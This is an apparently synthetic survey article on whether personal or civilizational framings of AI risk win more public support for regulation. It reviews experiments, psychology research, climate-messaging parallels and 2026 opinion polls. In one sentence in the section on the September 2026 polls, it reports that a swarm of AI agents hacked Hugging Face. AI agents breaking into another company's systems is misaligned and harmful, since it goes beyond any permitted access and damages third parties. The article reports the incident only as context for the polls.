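# Personal and civilizational framings of AI risk and public support for regulation

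## The two framings and what it means for one to work

Framing the risk of artificial intelligence (AI) means choosing which danger to stress when asking the public to support regulation. Two framings are common. A personal framing warns of concrete harm to the listener or their family, such as a lost job, a scam or exposed private data. A civilizational framing warns of a catastrophe for humanity, such as loss of human control or extinction. Since 2023, campaigners and scholars have disagreed about which framing builds more support for regulation, and about whether talk of extinction hinders regulation of other AI risks.

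Two invented messages show how a campaigner could argue for the same rule, which would require independent experts to test a powerful AI system for safety before a company releases it.

> AI could take your job, and companies are releasing it before anyone independent has checked it. Ask your representative to make safety testing mandatory.

> AI could wipe out humanity, and companies are releasing it before anyone independent has checked it. Ask your representative to make safety testing mandatory.

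The two messages propose the same rule and make the same request, but they describe different dangers. Political scientists call this emphasis framing, which means presenting an issue so that one consideration stands out, without changing the facts or the policy on offer. If the extinction message also reported that the median machine-learning researcher in one survey put a 5 percent chance on outcomes such as human extinction, its readers would have a fact that readers of the job message lacked. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes that figure as frequently cited. If the extinction message called for a ban on the most advanced systems instead of a test, its readers would be judging a different policy. In either case, emphasis alone could no longer explain a difference between the two groups' answers.

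In practice this distinction is hard to maintain. Most adults have heard that AI may lead to job losses, but mentioning extinction to people who have never met the argument tells them something new. The rule also addresses one danger better than the other. A safety test might catch a system that resists human control, but an employer could still replace staff with a system that passed. A reader might therefore take the threat to her job seriously and see no reason to ask for testing.

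### What the contrast bundles together

The distinction between personal and civilizational threats combines at least four differences: whether a threat falls on the self or on society, comes now or later, is concrete or abstract, and seems likely or unlikely. The table places eight common AI threats on these dimensions. The entries are rough judgements of how a typical adult would hear each threat, and the last column concerns impressions, which may be wrong.

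| Threat | Self or society | Now or later | Concrete or abstract | Seems likely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Self, or society if the message is about "jobs" in general | Now for some, later for most | Concrete | Fairly likely |
| Scams, such as a cloned voice | Self and family | Now | Concrete | Likely |
| Loss of privacy | Self | Now | Partly abstract, since the loss is often invisible | Likely |
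| Harm to one's child from a chatbot | Family | Now | Concrete | Severe harm seems rare but is easy to picture |
| Biased decisions in housing, policing or health care | Self for some groups, other people for the rest | Now | Concrete as a case, abstract as a statistic | Depends on who is listening |
| Data centres | Self for those who live nearby | Now or within a few years | Concrete | Depends on the place |
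| AI-enabled weapons | Society | Partly now, mostly later | Concrete image, distant setting | Uncertain |
| Extinction | Everyone, the listener included | Later, at a disputed date | Abstract | Unlikely to most people |

Extinction fits awkwardly under the civilizational framing because it would kill the listener along with everyone else, which makes it a personal threat in the plainest sense. However, an extinction message has no detail that singles the listener out.

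People answer a question about "your job" differently from one about "jobs" across the economy, though the wording differs by only a word or two. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% of Americans said they were concerned that AI would permanently put too many people out of work, and a Pew Research Center survey in which 32% of US workers expected AI to mean fewer job opportunities for themselves. The gap is only suggestive because the samples and questions differ. Still, a person can fear for the labour market without fearing for her own position, and a poll about "jobs" may mostly measure the wider fear.

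Threats to children are a different mixture. In a five-country survey that the same authors draw on, 69% of parents worried about a child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. That worry is as personal as any in the table, though presumably few of those parents had seen it happen at home.

If each of the four dimensions had only two settings, there would be sixteen kinds of message. A study that compares "AI could take your job" with "AI could wipe out humanity" tests two of them, and those two differ on every dimension. If the job message works better, the study can't show whether that is because it concerned the reader, was near in time, was easy to picture or was believed. Separating these explanations requires messages that differ on one dimension at a time, such as "your job" and "millions of jobs", or "your job this year" and "your job in twenty years". Psychological theory gives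 reasons to expect each dimension to matter, and some reasons to doubt it.

Many studies compare present-day harm, meaning harm AI already causes, with existential risk, rather than comparing personal with civilizational threats. Hoes and Gilardi, for example, had some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk and others read headlines about its immediate impact on society. The immediate risks included bias, misinformation and job losses. These are near in time and well documented, but a reader who has never been refused a flat by an algorithm is reading about bias that harms other people. A finding that the public worries more about present-day harms than about extinction therefore leaves open whether threats to people personally would worry them even more.

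Having a personal stake is also different from reading a personal message. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey on preferences for AI rules, respondents rate how much they expect AI to affect them personally in a given area, on a seven-point scale from "not affected at all" to "very much affected", and then say whether they expect the effect to be good or bad. Those questions measure expectations people already had before the survey. Even if people with a high stake favour regulation, telling everyone else about a personal threat might not make them favour it too.

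### Four meanings of "works"

A campaigner who says a message works may mean any of four things. The message may have raised worry, which is how concerned people feel, or policy support, which is whether they say they favour a given rule when asked. It may have raised salience, which is how high people rank an issue among the problems they think important. Or it may have achieved mobilization, which means getting people to act on their opinions, for example by signing a petition, contacting a representative or changing their vote.

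Pollsters measure worry by asking how concerned someone is about a named danger. They measure policy support by describing a rule and offering a scale from strong opposition to strong support. A standard measure of salience is the open question that Gallup (2026) asks Americans: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents get no list of answers, so AI is counted only if they name it themselves. Mobilization is the hardest to measure, and researchers often settle for asking what people would be willing to do.

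AI ranks much higher as a concern than as a priority. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI. But in the five-country survey, which covered about 2,000 people in each country in June 2025, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. American voters had similar priorities before the midterm elections of November 2026. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war came first. In an AP-NORC poll described in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. In a separate poll, 72% opposed an AI data center in their community, so a large majority can evidently dislike something without making it a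 priority when they vote.

Part of the explanation is that a person can become more worried about AI without becoming less worried about anything else, whereas salience is a ranking. Suppose a voter rates her worry about AI at 5 out of 10 and her worry about rent at 9. A good message that raises her worry about AI to 7 has increased it considerably, but the salience of AI hasn't changed because rent still ranks first.

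Policy support can also stay flat because it is already high. If four in five people favour safety testing, even an alarming message can win over only the remaining fifth. And worry need not make people want government action. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own employment with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position, so a frightening message about work might lead them to take a course rather than support regulation.

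Taking action is harder than answering a survey question because it requires time and some belief that it will make a difference. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on framing in politics generally. Framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions and negligible effects on behavior. The effects were also small in more realistic studies where people saw competing frames, as they do in actual campaigns. These results suggest, as a starting assumption, that an AI message will change worry or support more easily than behavior, and that an opponent's reply will weaken any effect it has.

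The reverse can also happen: a message can raise the salience of an issue without changing opinions about the rule. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for groups that want more public pressure on AI policy, are seeking this effect. They argue that the public already broadly favours strong regulation, but that elites and institutions decide the outcome when an issue is a low priority for voters. If they are right, a few more points of support for safety testing would help a campaign less than making AI a higher priority for voters.

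### How researchers test a message

Much of the stronger evidence comes from survey experiments. Hoes and Gilardi ran three, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and their studies contain most of the standard parts of such an experiment.

They assigned people to groups at random, so chance alone decided which message each person saw. With enough people, the groups resemble one another in age, politics, prior worry and everything else, so a difference in their answers afterwards must come from the message or from luck. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses a weaker design, a survey of an audience before and after a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. The attendees had chosen to come, and they all sat through the same event. Nobody can know how much the answers of similar people who stayed at home would have changed, or how many attendees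 gave the answer they thought the speakers would like.

The treatment effect of a message is the average difference in an outcome between people randomly shown it and a control group, who see no message or an irrelevant one. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, the control group saw no headlines. In the first of the three studies, headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by an average of 0.28 points on a five-point scale. For example, every reader may have moved by about a quarter of a point, or a little over a quarter of them may have moved by a full point and the rest not at all.

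Preregistration means that researchers write down their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data, which keeps them from trying many comparisons and presenting a successful one as the one they had planned. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, but with that many, some can appear to be confirmed by luck. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the message had no effect, is below 5 percent. If they tested 69 messages that had no effect, three or four would still meet that standard. A correction for testing many hypotheses makes the standard stricter to allow for this. In the third study, the existential headlines raised the same rating of AI's capability by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, with a p-value of 0.04. After correction, the p-value was 0.25, much too high for the result to be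 reliable.

A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between two stated options. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, respondents see two proposed AI regulations side by side, which can differ in whether they aim at safety or innovation, whether government or technology firms draft them, and whether they apply nationally or internationally. Respondents say which they prefer, and then, separately, how much they support or oppose each. The second question is needed because the choice alone doesn't show whether someone opposes both proposals or would accept either.

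Campaign groups often use a method related to forced choice called MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling), in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling messages from small sets. It is good at separating messages that everyone would otherwise rate highly, and it measures how strong each message is relative to the others in the test. But some message has to come last even if all of them persuade, and without a control group researchers can't tell whether the top message changes anyone's mind.

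### The dispute of 2023

The argument over the two framings took its current form in the spring and summer of 2023. In March, an open letter whose signatories included Elon Musk called for a temporary halt to AI development, citing a profound risk to humanity. In May, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton spoke publicly about the technology's dangers, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected that experts had been warning for years about harms that were already occurring. They wanted attention on "problems of today" and thought some of the warnings were science fiction presented as science.

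Two weeks later, on May 30, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also called it crucial to address the harms people were already experiencing, but the widely circulated statement did not mention them.

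*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) criticised the statement the day after its release. It argued that if the company executives who signed believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut their data centres and hand everything over to governments. About a month after the statement, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. They held that the image of an all-powerful machine suits technology firms because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (quoted in Price, 2024). The philosopher Huw Price quotes the editorial at length in *Big bang, low bar* in order to rebut it.

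Alex Hanna, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made the strongest version of this charge in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by management software. They contrasted these harms with the voluntary commitments AI companies had offered in the summer of 2023, which they considered toothless and aimed at theoretical dangers. They argued that corporate laboratories use the language of existential risk to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

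Defenders of the extinction warning mostly refused to choose between it and present harms. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, wrote that the doomsday risk was no reason to stop discussing present harms. Price agreed that responsible regulation has to deal with both, and added from risk management that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He took commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that might threaten humanity. This argument gives experts and governments a good reason to take the warning seriously, but it doesn't show whether repeating the warning to the public helps to pass a law, and Price did not claim that it did.

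Critics in this dispute argue that talk of extinction from AI draws public concern away from present-day harms, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. It is often paired with the accusation that such talk serves the companies, but either claim could be true without the other. A firm might profit from seeming to build something fearsome even if the public worried about bias and scams as much as before. The dispute was still going in May 2026, when Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that hides environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reproduces her remarks. Hoes and Gilardi tested the hypothesis on members of the public and found no consistent support for it. However, Hanna and Bender's complaint was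 largely about regulators, whose attention a survey of the public can't measure.

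## Why a personal threat might move people more, and why it might not

Most of the reasons to expect a personal threat to move people more come from psychological research that was not about AI. According to this research, people think vaguely about remote events, judge how common a danger is by how easily they can recall an example, remember information better when it concerns them, and care more about one victim than about a statistic. The opposing evidence is largely from political science, where decades of surveys have found that people's own interests poorly predict which policies they favour.

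### Distance and abstraction

Psychological distance is how remote an event feels in time, place, social connection or likelihood. Construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman began developing in the late 1990s, holds that people picture remote events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete detail. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theory with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and the couple's love for each other, but the day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

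If abstract thinking reduces concern, a warning about a cloned-voice scam should have more effect than one about extinction, which most people see as far off and unlikely.

However, *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* argues that, under the theory, bringing a threat closer should change how people reach a decision but won't necessarily make them more willing to act. In its two experiments, participants who thought of climate change as distant relied more on their scepticism when judging it, while those who thought of it as near relied more on fear. By the same logic, a message about a nearby AI harm might persuade people who are already afraid and have little effect on anyone else.

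The link between distance and abstraction is in doubt. Calderon and colleagues tested it on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Participants were randomly assigned to think about actions as near or distant, then chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. Locking a door, for instance, can be described as putting a key in the lock or as securing the house. In Liberman and Trope's original experiment, imagining actions in the distant future made people's choices more abstract by 0.92 standard deviations, a large effect. In the replication, the effect was 0.08. For spatial distance, it fell from 0.55 to 0.04, and for likelihood it was 0.03. Social distance appeared to make people think less abstractly, the opposite of the prediction, but this effect disappeared once the team controlled for how positive the answer options sounded.

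*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a reply defending the theory, attributes the failure to inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing instructions. It also presents a reanalysis and a new replication in which distance in time did have an effect. Inattention is a plausible explanation, since most of the laboratories gave participants course credit for taking part. But it can't explain the results of a separate project, *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), which repeated 20 published studies with larger samples and failed to replicate 19.

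None of this work involved messages about AI. If a scam warning turns out to persuade more people than an extinction warning, it would be unsafe to assume that abstract thinking explains the difference.

### Vivid cases, memory and single victims

In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, they asked whether letters such as K appear more often in first or third place in English words. Most people chose first place, because words that begin with K are easier to think of, although K is more common in third place.

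Trippenbach and colleagues apply the idea to Adam Raine, an American teenager whose suicide led to a lawsuit over his conversations with a chatbot. His story makes such deaths easy to imagine, so people may overestimate how common they are. The researchers note that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when suicides linked to AI became prominent in the press. The timing is suggestive, but the coverage also described legal action, and it may have prompted the searches by mentioning regulation.

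Extinction also has memorable examples, since most adults have seen or heard of *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that such films give audiences something to picture, but think the films also make an AI takeover seem like a plot for superhero villains. If so, people can easily imagine a machine catastrophe without believing in it.

The self-reference effect concerns memory. In 1977 Rogers, Kuiper and Kirker asked people a question about each of a series of adjectives, such as whether it was in large type, whether it rhymed with another word, or whether it described them. People later remembered the adjectives best when they had been asked whether the words described them. The experiment measured recall of adjectives, which is very different from support for a law.

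The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to help one particular person more than a group described by statistics. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) gave participants five dollars and a chance to donate some of it to a children's charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger affecting millions gave $1.14. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the experiment online with about a thousand people and found no such difference.

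Even if the effect is real, it is better evidence for making messages concrete than for making them about a threat to the listener. Rokia was a stranger to the donors, and her hunger posed no threat to them. Similarly, the details of a teenager's death may move people who have no children and never use a chatbot.

### Three barriers to an extinction message

Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that extinction messages face three barriers of their own: people avoid thinking about death, have a poor intuition for exponential growth, and have no personal experience they can relate to an AI takeover. All three come from general psychology, and the studies cited for them did not test messages about AI. The researchers' own message test compared themes with one another, so it can't show whether any of these barriers caused a low score.

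The argument about death relies on terror management theory, which holds that people who are reminded that they will die protect their self-esteem and worldview, often by minimising or rejecting the reminder. The theory's evidence comes from laboratory studies, and Trippenbach and colleagues add research on advertising and on conversations about cancer care. They infer that a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention and then make them dismiss the message. In 2022, Klein and colleagues reported that 21 laboratories had tried to reproduce one of the theory's standard results, that thoughts of death make people more defensive about their country, and had found little or no effect.

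Two cases that the researchers raise also fit the argument poorly. They recommend messages about children, though a child's suicide is also a reminder of death. They also count *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, among the films that mobilized the public. They argue that nuclear destruction was not remote from its audience's experience, because viewers knew the images of Hiroshima and many millions of people had lived through the Second World War. This supports the claim that people need personal reference points, but not the claim about death, since a film about nuclear war reminds viewers of their mortality at least as forcefully as a warning about AI.

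Exponential growth bias is better established. A quantity that doubles every year grows 32-fold in five years and about a thousandfold in ten, but most people guess far too low. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research in which even highly educated people made this mistake, including some who knew about the bias. They suggest this makes scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast in which AI speeds up its own development, feel unrealistic. The bias should matter most when people have to extrapolate a trend to understand a message. A statement that many AI researchers consider extinction possible doesn't require them to do this, though they may still doubt the researchers.

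The lack of personal reference points is a barrier because of the self-reference effect, which is that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so nobody can connect a warning about one to a memory. This is the most plausible of the three barriers, but the research behind it is more about memory than politics.

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies of how 2,147 people in the United States and China thought about human extinction in general. Participants thought that preventing extinction deserved far more resources than it receives. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but people thought it would have to be around 30% for prevention to be society's highest priority. Reasoning with participants did little to change their priorities.

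These answers are hard to reconcile with Trippenbach and colleagues' suggestion that much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the subject. The participants considered extinction, took it seriously and ranked it alongside other problems. Avoidance may still have some effect, since it is easier to answer a researcher's questions than to pay attention to an unwelcome message at home. But a campaigner who accepts these results would worry less about denial and more about how unlikely people think extinction is.

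### Self-interest and concern for society

A personal threat might not move people more, because people who stand to gain from a policy usually don't support it much more than others do. Sears, Lau, Tyler and Allen (1980) used data from a 1976 American election survey and found that self-interest had very little effect on policy preferences or voting. Ideology, party loyalty and racial prejudice predicted them much better. Lau and Heldman (2009), in *Self-Interest, Symbolic Attitudes, and Support for Public Policy*, found the same pattern in opinions about guaranteed jobs and national health insurance between 1972 and 2004. Sears and Funk reviewed the wider literature in the early 1990s and also concluded that self-interest usually matters little, with exceptions where the stakes are large and clear.

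People's views of the nation's condition often predict their political choices better than their personal circumstances do. Kinder and Kiewiet (1979) found that people's own economic troubles mattered less in voting for Congress than their judgements of the national economy. A voter who loses her job to AI may therefore be no keener on regulation than a neighbour who keeps his, though both may want it if they believe AI is harming the country's workers.

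One explanation, from Funk's (2000) *The dual influence of self-interest and societal interest in public opinion*, is that people often keep their private lives and government separate in their minds and see little effect of government on their own well-being. People may also not believe the danger applies to them in the first place. Tyler and Cook (1984) found that media reports could change people's view of how serious a danger was for society without changing their view of their own risk. That would fit the polls in which far more Americans worry that AI will cause job losses in general than expect it to reduce their own opportunities.

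This research weakens the case for personal messages, but it isn't good evidence for extinction messages either, because Kinder and Kiewiet's voters were judging familiar national conditions such as unemployment and prices. A warning that AI could put millions of people out of work is both concrete and about society, so on this evidence it might do better than a threat to the reader's own job or to humanity.

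Other studies do find clear effects of self-interest. Haselswerdt (2020), in *Carving Out*, tested policies that exempt some people by age, such as cuts to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Older people whom the cuts would spare responded in line with their own interests. de Benedictis-Kessner and Hankinson (2019), in *Concentrated Burdens*, found that both money and location affected opinions on opioid treatment policy. In two survey experiments that the political scientist Clayton Nall presented at the USC Bedrosian Center, messages about homeowners' own interests reduced support for dense housing, and appeals about its benefits for low- and middle-income families barely made up the loss. Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban, in ProSocial World's *We like to think people vote against their self interest*, reject the consensus that self-interest is a minor influence.

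In these three studies, the policy visibly helped or hurt a specific group of people. A homeowner can see how new flats next door might affect the value of the house, but an office worker can't easily see how a safety test for an advanced AI system would affect her salary. Personal messages about AI may therefore work better for rules that are clearly connected to the threat, such as a limit on selling personal data or a restriction on a nearby data centre.

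### Private responses to a personal threat

A frightened person can protect herself without asking the government for anything. In the AI focus groups, for example, workers saw retraining as their own responsibility. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* (Nobel and Hiscox, 2025) shows that making a threat more personal can increase interest in self-protection. In this field experiment, run with a bank, 12,985 Australian homeowners in fire-prone areas received emails about protecting their property from wildfires. A randomly chosen half of the emails mentioned the recipient's suburb, which doubled the share of people who clicked for more information, from 0.48% to 0.96%.

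The effect is large in relative terms but small in absolute terms, with 62 people clicking in one group and 31 in the other. The result is still useful evidence because the recipients were real customers who didn't know that researchers were comparing messages. However, the email offered them only a way to protect their own homes. The experiment can't show whether the same detail would have made them ask for better fire policy, or whether people who clear their gutters become less interested in politics.

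Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, measured private and political responses in the same experiment. They randomly assigned 31,324 Americans to one of 17 climate messages or to a control group. A message about the costs of climate change to households produced the largest increase in pledges to fly less and eat less beef, at six percentage points. A message about the power of collective action and the good feelings it brings produced the largest increase in political advocacy, also six points. Advocacy included signing a petition, writing to a representative and supporting climate-friendly politicians.

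The rankings are only weak evidence that messages about personal costs lead to private action and collective messages to political action. Neither top-ranked message did significantly better than its runner-up, and the runner-up on lifestyle pledges was the message about collective action. The household message also told readers that larger victories require people to act together. The experiment does show that a campaign can increase political action without making the threat more personal.

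### When climate change felt closer

Climate campaigners have long tried to make a global danger feel local and immediate, which makes their work the best-tested parallel to personal framing of AI. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviews the evidence for this strategy, and cognitive psychologist Ben Newell describes the review in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023). In 30 studies, the review found very little evidence that changing how distant climate change felt increased climate action. In 27 opinion polls from around the world, most people already saw climate change as happening now and nearby. People who saw it as more distant did not necessarily do less about it, and in some studies those who thought it affected faraway people were more willing to support action.

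Part of this critique may not apply to AI. A campaign can't gain much by telling people that climate change is close if they already think so, but most people regard extinction from AI as unlikely, so there is more distance to reduce. The finding that feeling closer to a threat doesn't reliably lead people to act is more relevant, because it applies even when a message succeeds in making the threat feel closer.

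The largest experiment in this field, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), found slightly more support for the strategy. It compared 11 interventions among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer raised belief in it by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, more than any other intervention. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. These effects are small, but belief was already at about 86 points, which left it little room to rise.

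Neither exercise increased effort on a tedious task in which each page participants completed, up to eight, paid for the planting of a real tree. No intervention did better than the control group, and these two appeared to reduce the number of pages completed. They took longer than most of the other interventions, so some participants may have run out of patience, but some of the negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for the time spent.

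In the same experiment, messages that induced negative emotions increased willingness to share climate information on social media by 12 percentage points, the largest gain on that measure. But they reduced support for climate policy among people with low to moderate belief in climate change. A frightening post about AI could likewise spread widely but reduce support for regulation among the doubters a campaign needs to persuade.

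Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tested a very personal climate message. They showed American parents a factual report, a letter from an imaginary person in 2050, or a letter in the voice of their own future child, with the child's name and location. Among the 1,654 parents in the final sample, both letters increased empathy for future generations. Neither had a detectable effect on policy support or on donations to a tree-planting charity, and the child's letter did no better than the stranger's. The control group also read about climate change, so the study tested the effect of a personal voice and could not show whether the information itself had an effect. The final sample also excluded people who had not read both of the futures they were offered, which left fewer parents in the letter groups and makes the comparison less reliable.

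Local detail can even reduce concern. 2035 Initiative's *Top-down maps of sea-level rise can undermine public concern* summarises research by Mildenberger, Lubell and Hummel (2019) on maps that show which areas will flood. The maps may lower concern, particularly among people who accept climate science, perhaps because they draw attention to private property and away from shared roads and local businesses. Someone who sees that her house is outside the flood zone learns that she is safer than she thought. A message about AI and jobs could similarly reassure a plumber or a nurse.

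Some studies do find that closer threats move people more. In a German online experiment, *Distance to climate change consequences reduces willingness to engage in low-cost mitigation*, people were less willing to take low-cost steps against climate change when its consequences were further away. Real exposure also seems to matter. Gazmararian and Milner, in *Experience and Self-Interest*, argue that people in vulnerable places are more likely to respond to extreme weather with greater concern and more support for climate policy. *Rising seas, rising concerns* (2026) reports that coastal residents affected by rising seas are more likely to support such policy. The link was strongest among people firmly attached to their community, not those with the most money at stake.

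If AI follows the same pattern, actual layoffs and scams could change opinions in a way that messages about them do not. The coastal results also suggest that people may be defending their town as much as their property, which would again make the local community a better subject for messages than the individual listener.

### Rival predictions

The two sides expect different results from experiments and campaigns on AI.

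For policy support:

- If threats to the self matter most, "AI could take your job" should raise support for regulation more than "AI could take millions of jobs". If concern for society matters more, the message about millions should do at least as well.
- If the advantage comes from concrete detail, a story about a stranger whom AI has harmed should work as well as a threat to the reader, and both should do better than a warning about extinction.
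- If people reject reminders of death, extinction messages should fail even among those who think the danger is likely. If the trouble is disbelief, the messages should work on exactly those people.
- If self-interest needs a visible connection to the rule, a message about jobs should increase support for limits on layoffs more than for safety testing.

For action:

- If personal threats mobilize people, they should produce more petition signatures and more calls to representatives. If people respond privately, the same threats should increase interest in retraining or privacy settings and leave political action unchanged.
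- If people mainly lack confidence that action will help, evidence that earlier campaigns succeeded should increase political action more than a switch from one threat to another.

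## What opinion polls show about personal and catastrophic worries

Opinion polls show what people worry about before they hear from campaigners, but they can't test these predictions because everyone polled normally hears the same questions. In American polls from 2026, most people worry about both everyday and catastrophic dangers from AI, and which worry ranks higher depends largely on how the pollster asks.

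### The polls of September 2026

Three national polls came out between September 18 and October 8, 2026, after a summer of alarming news. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), such incidents led Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to promise to slow development of the most advanced systems. The polls may have measured public worry when it was unusually high.

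Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. It found that 73% were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival". Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good than harm.

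More people supported rules than held any one of these worries. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Offered four views of how fast American companies should proceed, 47% of respondents chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

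Ortutay and Sanders (2026) describe a poll of 2,140 adults in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research conducted the poll from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. It found that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the country's workforce. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

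CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They also worry that AI may take jobs, though they are optimistic about its use in science. Like Quinnipiac's respondents, they prefer slowing AI development to stopping it.

### Which danger worries people more

Some poll figures on personal and catastrophic worries aren't directly comparable because they come from different kinds of questions. For example, 73% of people told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival, while 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The survival question is about a possibility, while the daily-life question requires people to weigh harm against benefit and predict the result. Someone who finds AI useful at work every day could still be concerned that it might eventually kill everyone.

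Respondents chose human misuse over autonomous agents by 52% to 33%, but both options described harm to humanity. Someone who chose misuse may have been thinking of a terrorist with an AI-designed weapon. The result therefore mainly concerns who people expect to cause a disaster, and it does not show that messages about scams would work better than messages about rogue machines.

A fairer comparison uses the same scale for both dangers. The AP-NORC poll did this when it asked about the government's priorities, and human control and protection of workers came out about equal. The Seismic Foundation's five-country survey from June 2025 also shows little difference. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 57% of its respondents were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. They put concern about losing control of AI at around 60% in various polls, including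 their own. They conclude that jobs and relationships are much better subjects for a campaign, but the number of people worried about each danger doesn't support that preference.

In its Pulse survey of about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charitable funders, had about half of the respondents rate their agreement with general statements about AI from -3 to +3. A statement of concern about issues such as biased algorithms and privacy violations averaged 1.4, and a statement that AI poses significant danger averaged 1.2. A version of the first statement that prioritised such issues over more speculative harms averaged 1.0. People who agreed more with any one of these statements tended to agree more with the others, even though the last one plays down severe risks. The public evidently doesn't divide into the two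 camps that argued with each other in 2023.

The gap becomes much larger when researchers separate how likely a danger is from how bad it would be. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered voters and 120 AI experts to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 AI scenarios, ranging from economic instability and loss of privacy to the collapse of civilization. Both groups considered existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much more damaging if they happened. Voters thought existential risks were more likely than the experts did.

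Trippenbach and colleagues accurately cite this study as evidence that the public considers catastrophe unlikely, but they leave out that respondents rated its impact as high. As Price argued, an unlikely disaster can still deserve attention if it would be severe enough. The study also predates the incidents of 2026, which may have made catastrophe seem more likely.

| What people rated | Everyday or economic danger | Catastrophic danger |
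|---|---|---|
| Importance for government, Ortutay and Sanders | Protecting workers: about 8 in 10 extremely or very important | Keeping AI under human control: about 8 in 10 |
| Concern, Trippenbach and colleagues | Jobs: 57%; relationships: 60% | Losing control of AI: around 60% |
| Agreement from -3 to +3, Rethink Priorities | Bias and privacy: 1.4 | Significant danger: 1.2 |
| Likelihood, Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Higher | Lower |
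| Impact, Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Lower | Higher |

### Harm to society and harm to oneself

Almost everything in the middle column of that table is a danger to people in general. "Protecting the country's workforce," for example, isn't about the respondent's own job. Respondents report much less worry in polls that ask about dangers to them personally.

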